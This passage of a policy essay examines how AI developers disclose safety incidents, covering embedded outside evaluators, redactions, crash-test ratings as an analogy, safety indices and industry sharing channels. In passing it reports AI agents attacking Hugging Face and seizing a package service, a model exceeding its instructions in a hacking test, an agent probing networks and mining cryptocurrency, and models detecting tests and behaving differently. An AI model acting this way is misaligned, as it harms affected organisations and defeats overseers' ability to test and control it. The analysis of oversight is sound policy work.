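Suppose customers know that every developer had between zero and four serious incidents last year, with each number equally likely. If all developers stay silent, customers assume each had the average, which is two. Developers with zero or one would rather prove their number. Customers then realise that the silent developers had two, three or four, and raise their estimate to three, so developers with two publish as well. That leaves developers with three or four, whose average is 3.5, so those with three also have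 a reason to publish. In the end only developers with four stay silent, and customers can infer their number from the silence.

The argument depends on customers knowing that the developer has something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that it fails when they are unsure. Customers are usually unsure about AI incidents, because a developer that has had none can hardly prove it.

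Suppose 20 of 100 developers have had a serious incident, and each would lose $50m if customers knew about it. If all 100 stay silent, customers will think each has a 20 per cent chance of having had an incident, and that suspicion will cost each developer about $10m. Silence therefore saves a developer that had an incident about $40m. A developer that had none would pay up to $10m to prove it, but has no way to do so.

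Other companies' honesty makes this worse because it makes the silent ones look safer. If 10 of the 20 companies with something to hide disclose it, 90 companies remain silent, and the chance that any one of them is hiding something falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

Trade secrets give companies another excuse for withholding information. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia showed that a company may still withhold information that everyone knows it has if competitors could use it. Readers cannot be sure whether the company is hiding bad news or only protecting a good method.

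An outside investigator with wide access could fix much of this by confirming that a developer looked properly and found nothing. In the example, each of the 80 clean developers would pay for that confirmation if it cost less than $10m. Once they all had it, outsiders would again take a developer's silence as a sign that it was hiding a failure.

### What outside investigators add

Investigators have already changed what the public knows by correcting both companies' account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, and might not have found it otherwise.

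Sometimes an outsider reports a failure before the developer does. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had acted beyond its instructions during a hacking test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came 11 weeks later.

In October Anthropic gave METR staff access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive facts, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that it cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence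 about safety is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, so the evaluators see it and publish their reasoning about the risks.

A separate agreement covers METR's investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. It runs for eight weeks, with the option to extend. Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with the investigators.

OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Transluce's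 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Critics soon pointed out that the pilot gave less than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the partners credible and the work valuable but thought the pilot fell short of the pledge. By December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might be unable to reach a firm conclusion. The public knows this because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits on its work. Limits on scope can stop investigators from finding anything to warn about, whereas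 a delay matters most when a warning is urgent.

### How much the redactions hide

METR's first big test of these terms concerned the speed of Anthropic's research, a highly sensitive subject commercially. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal data and interviewed researchers. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

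*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how Anthropic's public wording differed from its private wording. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

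An earlier report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had much lighter redactions. It examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the report. These two cases suggest, though only weakly, that companies are more willing to disclose evidence of misbehaviour than evidence of how fast they are improving. An incident that began in training could involve both kinds of evidence.

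METR has the right to tell people that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers can discount conclusions that rest on text they can't see. Anthropic has also committed to asking reviewers of one of its risk reports whether the redactions were appropriate, which gives someone who has read the redacted text a chance to object.

A harsher view is that evaluators who depend on a company's permission cannot hold it to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to AI companies and Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's access at any time. The criticism is fair about METR's power, since METR cannot fine anyone or stop a launch. It is less convincing about METR's ability to inform the public, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic within three weeks of the October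 announcement, and Anthropic would attract attention by expelling it.

### What a reader can infer

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues for publishing more. She says publication is the main way competitors learn about each other's safety work, because private exchanges are socially and legally awkward. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read rivals' papers and risk reports for practical ideas, though these rarely include enough detail to be as useful as they could be. Publication also brings in scientists who have no stake in faster AI development.

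OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find incidents of its own within days. OpenAI has disclosed a reward that went wrong, and Anthropic has described faults in the systems that run Claude. Neither company appears to have lost ground to a competitor as a result. This evidence is limited because the companies chose which details to publish, and presumably chose ones that would do them little harm. Still, it weakens the case of any developer that refuses to publish comparable details on the ground that disclosing any technical detail would be ruinous.

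Published incidents can't show how often incidents occur, because their number depends on how many happened, what share the developer noticed and what share of those it published. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents and publish half of the ones they notice. The first notices 80 and publishes 40. The second has poor monitoring, notices 20 and publishes 10, so it looks four times as safe. The share that a company publishes can also be small. OpenAI had published only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it described to California.

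Incident figures can mislead even when they include the total number of runs. Anthropic found unauthorised break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, whereas the Institute had deliberately given its test internet access. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, and readers can't use them to compare Claude with another company's model.

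A reader can learn from a postmortem that a certain failure is possible and, if the explanation is specific, how to look for it elsewhere. To find out how common the failure is, someone would have to run the same search on every developer's records and publish the totals along with how much use the records cover. Evaluators with access to several companies are best placed to do this, provided the companies do not redact the totals.

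## Car crash-test ratings as a model of open competition on safety

Carmakers compete publicly on safety, which airlines have avoided. Outside organisations in the United States and Europe crash new cars and publish the scores, so buyers can compare makes. In Savage's model of airline competition, customers pay extra for safety only if they can see the difference between products. Crash tests show buyers that difference before anyone gets hurt, without requiring carmakers to report their failures.

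### How a car earns its stars

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, started the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in the late 1970s. It chooses the tests and the models, buys the cars from dealers and pays laboratories to crash them. In the frontal test, a car carrying two dummies hits a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour. Sensors record what happens to each dummy's head, neck, chest and thighs, and NHTSA converts each measurement into a probability of injury. It then works out the probability of at least one of these injuries,

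P = 1 − (1 − P_head)(1 − P_neck)(1 − P_chest)(1 − P_thigh),

and divides it by a baseline of 15 per cent. Suppose the four probabilities are 2, 4, 3 and 1 per cent. P is then about 9.7 per cent, or 0.64 times the baseline. Anything below 0.67 earns five stars, and anything from there up to 1 earns four. The overall rating also takes in side crashes and the risk of rolling over.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995. It chooses its own tests and buys most of the cars, though for some long-running tests it accepts the maker's results and spot-checks them. It rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based on how far the structure pushes into the cabin, the forces on the dummy, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement. Cars get demerits for specific faults. In the small overlap test, for example,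 a car gets two demerits if the dummy's head only partly engages the airbag and four if the head barely touches it.

Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups back Euro NCAP, which published its first results in 1997. It buys cars from dealers or picks them at random from those a maker has built. A car needs a minimum score in each of several areas to earn a given number of stars, so driver assistance can't make up for weak crash protection. Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall explain in *Comparison of Euro NCAP Test Results with Folksam Car Model Safety Ratings* that the programme is meant to encourage best practice, not to predict what happens in real crashes.

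### Whether better-rated cars save lives

Crash-test ratings predict deaths, and the evidence is strongest for side impacts. *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) calculated the share of American drivers in left-side crashes between 2000 and 2009 who died. The study adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, and included only vehicles with standard side airbags so that airbags alone would not explain the result. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 70 per cent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor, and even drivers of vehicles rated marginal were 49 per cent less likely.

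Collisions between two cars allow a neater comparison, because both drivers are in the same crash. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) found that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer for severe and fatal injuries, with no significant difference for minor ones. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found that the odds of dying in a head-on crash were 74 per cent lower in a car rated good than in one rated poor, with a plausible range of 28 to 91 per cent. In a wider set of crashes between similar vehicles, the odds were 34 per cent lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

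Drivers of cars with high US government safety ratings were also less likely to die in fatal head-on collisions from 1978 to 1992, according to an analysis described in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity*.

IIHS researchers did some of this work on their own employer's ratings, so they had an interest in finding that the tests work. But they used public records of deaths, which limits how much that interest could affect the results.

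There is much less good evidence on whether ratings affect sales. A maker usually strengthens a car during a redesign that also changes its looks, engine and price, so a later rise in sales is weak evidence that the rating caused it. Makers at least act as though scores matter. According to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Bad Crash Test results for Luxury Cars* (2012), the industry follows IIHS's results closely, often changes designs in response, and frequently promotes good scores.

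Vehicles improved quickly. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Crash Tests are Good Predictor of what will Happen to Occupants* (2004) reports that at least half the vehicles IIHS tested in 1995–96 were rated marginal or poor in the original frontal test, while virtually all those tested in 2002–03 were rated good. As a result, even buyers who had never looked at a rating got stronger cars.

### The small overlap test

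By 2012, nearly every car did well in that original test, which crashes 40 per cent of the car's front into a barrier. But people were still dying in frontal crashes, and about a quarter of the serious ones involved only the front corner, as when a car clips a tree. So IIHS added a small overlap test, in which 25 per cent of the front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The impact mostly misses the structure that absorbs energy in other frontal crashes.

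The first 11 cars tested were midsize luxury and near-luxury models. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned a good rating. The Mercedes C-Class, Audi A4 and two Lexus models were rated poor. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016, and that nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

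According to the same publication, IIHS moved the barrier to the passenger's side and tested seven small SUVs that were all good on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson was also good on the passenger's side. Three were acceptable, two were marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than it had on the driver's side, and a door came open.

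IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles quickly, so some of the difference between the two sides was a reasonable short-term choice. But makers had not neglected the passenger's side in the older 40 per cent overlap test, because they sell the same designs in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash the other side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so makers did not have that reason to strengthen both sides.

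IIHS then started rating the passenger's side. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that of the 13 cars with top driver-side ratings in the first official round, one was rated acceptable on the passenger's side, two were rated marginal and the rest did better. By 2023 nearly every vehicle was rated good on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Designing to the test is therefore less of a problem when the tester notices and can change the test.

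Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found a modest benefit. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of those rated poor. Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the figure covers every kind of frontal crash. If a quarter of the deaths came from small overlap crashes and the rating made no difference in the others, the reduction in the risk of death in small overlap crashes would be 12 / 0.25, or about 48 per cent.

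### What the maker can keep secret

A crash test avoids most of the conflict over secrecy because the tester measures a product that anyone can buy. Toyota did not have to explain how it had designed the RAV4, or report that the passenger's side was weak. Competitors could learn the score, but to learn how to build a better car they would have had to buy a RAV4 and take it apart, which they could do without the test.

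The same arrangement leaves the tester unable to explain some results. When IIHS engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4's two sides differed. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides but performed much worse on the passenger side. The engineers thought Subaru had probably used thicker or stronger material on one side, which a visual inspection can't show. An incident report from Subaru could have shown whether they were right.

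Tests also miss hazards that nobody has thought to test. General Motors fitted small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. A crash test of a new car with the ignition on would not reveal this. Some GM engineers knew of the problem about ten years before the recall began in 2014, and a compensation fund later linked it to 124 deaths. Competing on crash-test scores throughout that time did not lead GM to disclose the defect.

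Raters also depend on incident data. IIHS added the small overlap test because it had studied real crashes, which police and federal agencies record whether or not the carmaker wants them to. Without those records, IIHS might have kept giving good ratings to cars that protected people poorly in a quarter of serious frontal crashes.

### How outsiders rate AI

The best-known comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades company practices more than products. For this fourth edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators, which they could weigh as they liked within each area. The institute averaged their grades, and the highest possible score was 4.3.

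| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | No |

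Unlike a crash test, the index relies mainly on what companies disclose, so it doesn't avoid the secrecy problem. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true, and that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to a crash test. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that testers send a model a set of prompts, and other AI models judge which answers break a written standard. The grades run from poor to excellent and mostly depend on a comparison with openly available models, which serve as the reference. Under version 1.0, a model is graded good if it breaks the standard between half and one and a half times as often as the reference, and very good if it does so less often than that. If the reference breaks the standard on 4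 per cent of prompts, a model that does so on 5 per cent is good and one that does so on 1.5 per cent is very good.

Several frontier models have earned one of those two grades. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that every model did worse when testers tried to get round its safeguards. MLCommons has a separate test for such attacks, which it still describes as a draft.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured the same weakness in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by testing how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's attempts. Like a good crash test, the comparison tested all four models under identical conditions, and FAR.AI published a result that any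 customer can understand. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a December tracker also found large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

Government testers can get models that no customer can buy, but they don't usually publish a score. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners so that the US government could assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). Carmakers and their customers know exactly which test a car has to pass, but the White House decided not to publish its framework for assessing AI models, according to a later issue of the same newsletter, *AISN #79* (2026).

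Outside checks are becoming harder for developers to avoid. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills would create a regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

### Where AI differs from cars

Unlike a car's frame, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly do this in safety tests. The car industry's closest parallel is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to study logs of real use, but these belong to the developer and its customers, so secrecy would again be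 a barrier.

Models also change faster than anyone can rate them by hand. The Future of Life Institute assessed GPT-5.5 using evidence collected up to 3 June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades on 7 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. This is less of a problem for automated tests. Running AILuminate again costs far less than crashing another car, so a tester could repeat it with every update.

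Internal models are harder to rate because outsiders can't buy them. A system modelled on crash tests would have missed the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Even models intended for release can go without outside checks for a while. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other developer disclosed how outside testing and internal use were related.

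The most serious difference is that there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Teoh and Lund could check IIHS's ratings because a death is easy to define, and American records contain tens of thousands of road deaths a year, along with estimates of how many drivers crashed and survived. AI ratings can't be checked this way until developers' incident counts are comparable, so nobody can know whether a model with a very good grade causes half as much harm as one with a fair grade, or just as much.

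More data may not be enough to make ratings reliable for the rarest failures. Airline crashes are so infrequent that Barnett could not reliably distinguish between groups of airlines on safety, and a catastrophic loss of control over an AI system would be rarer still. Ratings are better suited to common failures, such as harmful answers and weak safeguards, which a tester can provoke thousands of times.

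### Whether ratings reward honesty

Public scoring can prompt companies to disclose information. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. In the next edition, Meta answered the survey and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI didn't answer and fell from fourth to seventh. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, but it can't explain most of these changes. Reviewers also credited Meta with a fuller safety framework and criticised xAI because its Grok model had generated sexualised images of children.

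Incidents are a harder case, because the index counts them in two places. An indicator under "information sharing" rewards companies that report incidents. A new indicator under "current harms" records serious incidents and how the company responded. Anthropic's account of the Chinese espionage campaign appears under both.

During a training run, Alibaba's ROME agent probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba described this in a research paper, and the index lists it as the company's major safety incident. A reviewer credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed it", so being open about the incident probably limited the harm to the company. But Google did not disclose Gemini's May break-ins until September, so the July index could not count them.

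The earlier comparison between disclosing a failure and hiding it can also show how much credit a rating would have to give for honesty. Suppose it deducts d points for each incident it knows about and gives c points back to a company that reported the incident itself. If others uncover a concealed incident, which happens with probability h, the company loses a further k points. Reporting costs d − c, and silence costs h(d + k) on average, so reporting is better for the company's score when

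c > d − h(d + k).

With d at 10, k at 20 and a 10 per cent chance of discovery, c has to be more than 7, so the credit would have to restore most of the loss in the rating. If outside investigators had enough access to raise the chance of discovery above one in three, the company would do better to report even with no credit. This is another reason to give evaluators wide access.

A rating can avoid part of the problem by scoring how a company responds to incidents instead of counting them. It could measure how quickly the company detected a failure, told the people affected and published a cause, and deduct points only for incidents that somebody else had to reveal. The Future of Life Institute already asks its reviewers to consider a company's response. But the reviewers have no fixed weights to apply, so a developer deciding whether to publish an incident can't predict how they will judge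 the disclosure.

Companies may also tailor their disclosures to what the index scores, as carmakers tailored their designs to the crash test. The index lists nine reports for OpenAI and three for Anthropic under public incident notification, and all twelve are about other people misusing the companies' models. Giving separate credit for accounts of a company's own failures would be the equivalent of moving the crash-test barrier to the passenger's side.

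Defenders of the airline norm fear that companies would stop sharing incidents if they competed on safety. Car ratings don't settle whether they would, because US law requires carmakers to report safety defects. NHTSA fined GM $35m for reporting its ignition switch defect late. AI developers have more room to stay silent, since the state laws require so little detail. A rating that penalized them for publishing more could therefore deprive the public of its best source of information about why models fail.

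## How AI companies share incidents with one another, and whether they could stop competing on safety

A developer that doesn't want to publish an incident can still warn its competitors in private. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange some kinds of safety information.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary arrangement that took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers. Members can share three kinds of information:

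- vulnerabilities, such as poisoned training data or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training)
- threats, meaning attempts by outsiders to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

An account of agents escaping from a test would fit under the last heading, but no member has to send one. An account of a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions would probably fall outside the agreement, which covers serious risks to national security and public safety.

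In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine purposes for which members can use the information they receive. Most concern defence, such as detecting threats, testing models and planning for emergencies. One lets a member change how it develops models, but only for safety, for example by generating training data to close a known safety gap. Disputes are most likely over this purpose, because closing a safety gap can also improve the product.

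The public knows little about how members use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used them to improve their models. Members also developed test data and guidance for handling questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that three members were using the Forum to detect distillation. In all these examples the members face a common opponent. The Forum has not published the number of reports it has handled, or an example of a member telling the others about its own failure.

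A working channel for reporting such failures might have helped in the case of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had privately warned the Forum's other members after its agents took control of the shared package service in June 2026, Anthropic might have checked its own tests weeks earlier. There is no public sign that OpenAI sent such a warning through the Forum, though it may not have understood in June how serious the problem was.

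Several important developers are not members of the Forum, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership. It told a government workshop in May that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, so it doesn't pass on the reports that California or the EU receives.

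### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as Claude or better on most of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more of them but also got more wrong.

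The exchange required neither company to disclose much secret information, because a customer could have sent the models similar prompts. For the same reason, it couldn't reveal incidents inside either company. But it showed that competitors can criticise each other's products in public and still cooperate. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

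### The cooperation of September 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a permanent AI standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks began before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for such coordination on 12 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traced the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision.

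Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight too, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they decided to go ahead with a new standards body without it and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models before release and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would probably be outside the first round of assessments.

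Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, cited airlines as a precedent for this cooperation. The precedent supports the companies' original plan better than their current one, because the US government takes part in the main American programmes through which airlines share safety information. A common standard for incident reports would still be useful, but competitors won't learn from the reports unless someone shares the reports with them.

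### Proposals for an information centre

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The leaders ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

One model is the information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies in an industry warn each other about cyberattacks. American financial firms set theirs up in 1999. In 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that this centre would serve companies that use AI in critical infrastructure, not those that develop frontier models. They propose a centre for five developers, four cloud companies and four security agencies.

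*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes legal duties instead. It reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU law does not require developers to share their lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI wants regulators to make sure these lessons are shared and to require reports of near misses.

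| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Main weakness for incident lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members can stay silent |
| AI Action Plan's centre | Infrastructure companies and federal agencies | Threats to AI security | Leaves out developers' own systems |
| Banerjee and Aarne's centre | Developers, cloud companies and security agencies | Incident reports, attack methods and government intelligence | Deals mainly with attacks, not developers' mistakes |
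| Planned Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Standards for reporting and testing | Unclear enforcement powers |
| GovAI's proposal | Developers and regulators | Serious incidents, near misses and plans to fix them | Needs new legislation |

The centre Banerjee and Aarne propose would give developers information they can't get from each other, such as warnings based on secret intelligence. But its members would include the FBI, and a company may hesitate to describe its own mistakes to a law enforcement agency. Banerjee and Aarne also want the Department of Homeland Security to create a safe harbour for sharing information about attacks such as data poisoning, because existing antitrust protections may not cover it. The department's safe harbour would not stop private lawsuits, so Congress would probably have to pass a law.

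### What a trusted intermediary would do

An intermediary that is neither a competitor nor a regulator could collect reports, check them and pass on the lessons. For example, OpenAI could have sent such an intermediary an account of its June near miss, in which agents took control of the package service.

An OpenAI engineer could start the process with a phone call, under a standing agreement that keeps such calls confidential. The engineer would need to explain only what happened and whether other companies might have the same weakness. A fuller account could follow once OpenAI understood the cause. The Forum's advice that sharing should not trigger a legal duty to report is especially important here, because having to consult a lawyer first would delay the call.

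The intermediary's staff would then visit OpenAI to read the logs, so the records would never leave the building. They would check what the agents did and whether the evidence supported OpenAI's explanation. This would take skill and time, as the Hugging Face investigators' six days at OpenAI suggest. Checking reports would also discourage members from submitting only trivial failures.

Next, the staff would write a version for other developers. It would explain how the agents took control of the service and which warning signs to look for, but leave out the model's name, the number of agents, launch plans and most details of training. OpenAI could object to particular details, and an independent lawyer would settle disputes within a day or two. OpenAI could not block the whole warning, because with that power it might approve only reports that made it look good.

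Before sending the warning, the intermediary could ask every member whether its agents had ever misused a shared service, which would show whether the problem was common. If all members described causes in the same way, the intermediary could also combine their reports and find patterns that no company could see alone.

Urgent alerts would go the same day to named security staff at each developer, and less urgent lessons could go in a monthly summary. JFrog, which makes the package software, should get the alert too.

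The intermediary could base its access rules on the Traffic Light Protocol, which companies use in computer security to label sensitive documents. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly, amber is for people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it, green is for the wider community, and clear is for anyone. A reward formula might be labelled red, and advice on isolating package services might be labelled green. The system should record who opens each document, and sales and product planning staff should not have access to red or amber material.

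Punishing misuse of reports is difficult in a small group. If the intermediary expels one of five developers, that company loses four sources of reports, but each of the others also loses one of its four. They would be especially reluctant to expel the company with the most advanced models, because its warnings are the most valuable. It would be easier to enforce smaller penalties, such as a two-month delay on non-urgent reports or a fixed fine for using a report in a sales pitch.

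METR is already close to being an intermediary, because its staff have access to confidential material at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But they have that access to assess the companies, and they would need separate permission from both to pass warnings between them.

### Why removing the name may not hide the source

Removing the name from a report protects an airline better than an AI developer, because frontier developers are few and their models differ.

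Suppose five developers belong to an exchange, and each is equally likely to have sent an anonymous report. An outsider would give each a 20 per cent chance of being the source. A member that didn't send the report can rule itself out, so it would give each of the other four a 25 per cent chance.

Now suppose the report describes hundreds of agents dividing up a cyberattack, and only C has a model that can do this. If B knows that, it can identify C immediately. If B is unsure, it can still make a good guess. Say B thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that C has this capability and a 10 per cent chance for each of A, D and E, and that any company with the capability is equally likely to have had the incident. The probability that C sent the report is then

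0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 75 per cent.

Mentioning the capability triples B's estimate, from 25 to 75 per cent. If the report describes only agents misusing a shared service, and agents at all five companies could do that, the estimate stays at 25 per cent.

Totals can also reveal too much. Suppose the exchange announces that its five members had 12 incidents last quarter. If B had three, it knows that the other four had nine. If A and D had two each and share their counts with B, all three know that C and E had five between them. The 1996 American health care policy on sharing prices and costs required at least five contributors to each figure, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data. Five AI developers would only just meet the first condition. A developer that had lost control of its agents 80 times, as OpenAI told California it had, would probably break the second.

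An intermediary can sometimes solve this problem by waiting until a second company confirms a similar incident. For example, other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so a warning about these boards after the Hugging Face attack could truthfully have described an industry-wide problem. Waiting doesn't work if the danger is urgent or only one company has seen it.

The intermediary could also send developers a test instead of a description of the incident. For C's incident, it could build an exercise with impossible tasks and a poorly isolated service, which the other developers would run on their own agents. They would learn whether they had the same problem without reading about C's model. But the exercise might take weeks to build, and a rival could still wonder what had prompted the intermediary to test agents on impossible tasks.

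When neither method works, C should assume that its competitors will identify it. It then has to rely on their promise not to use the incident against it.

### Sharing lessons with competitors

The airline norm combines three commitments that AI developers could adopt separately: to share lessons from incidents, not to use a rival's reported incident in marketing, and not to advertise that one company is safer than another.

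Developers could start by promising to share lessons about containment and monitoring within a fixed time, while sharing training methods would remain optional. As the Hugging Face case showed, many useful lessons are about containment and monitoring and reveal few secrets. Antitrust law probably allows such a promise if the reports leave out product plans.

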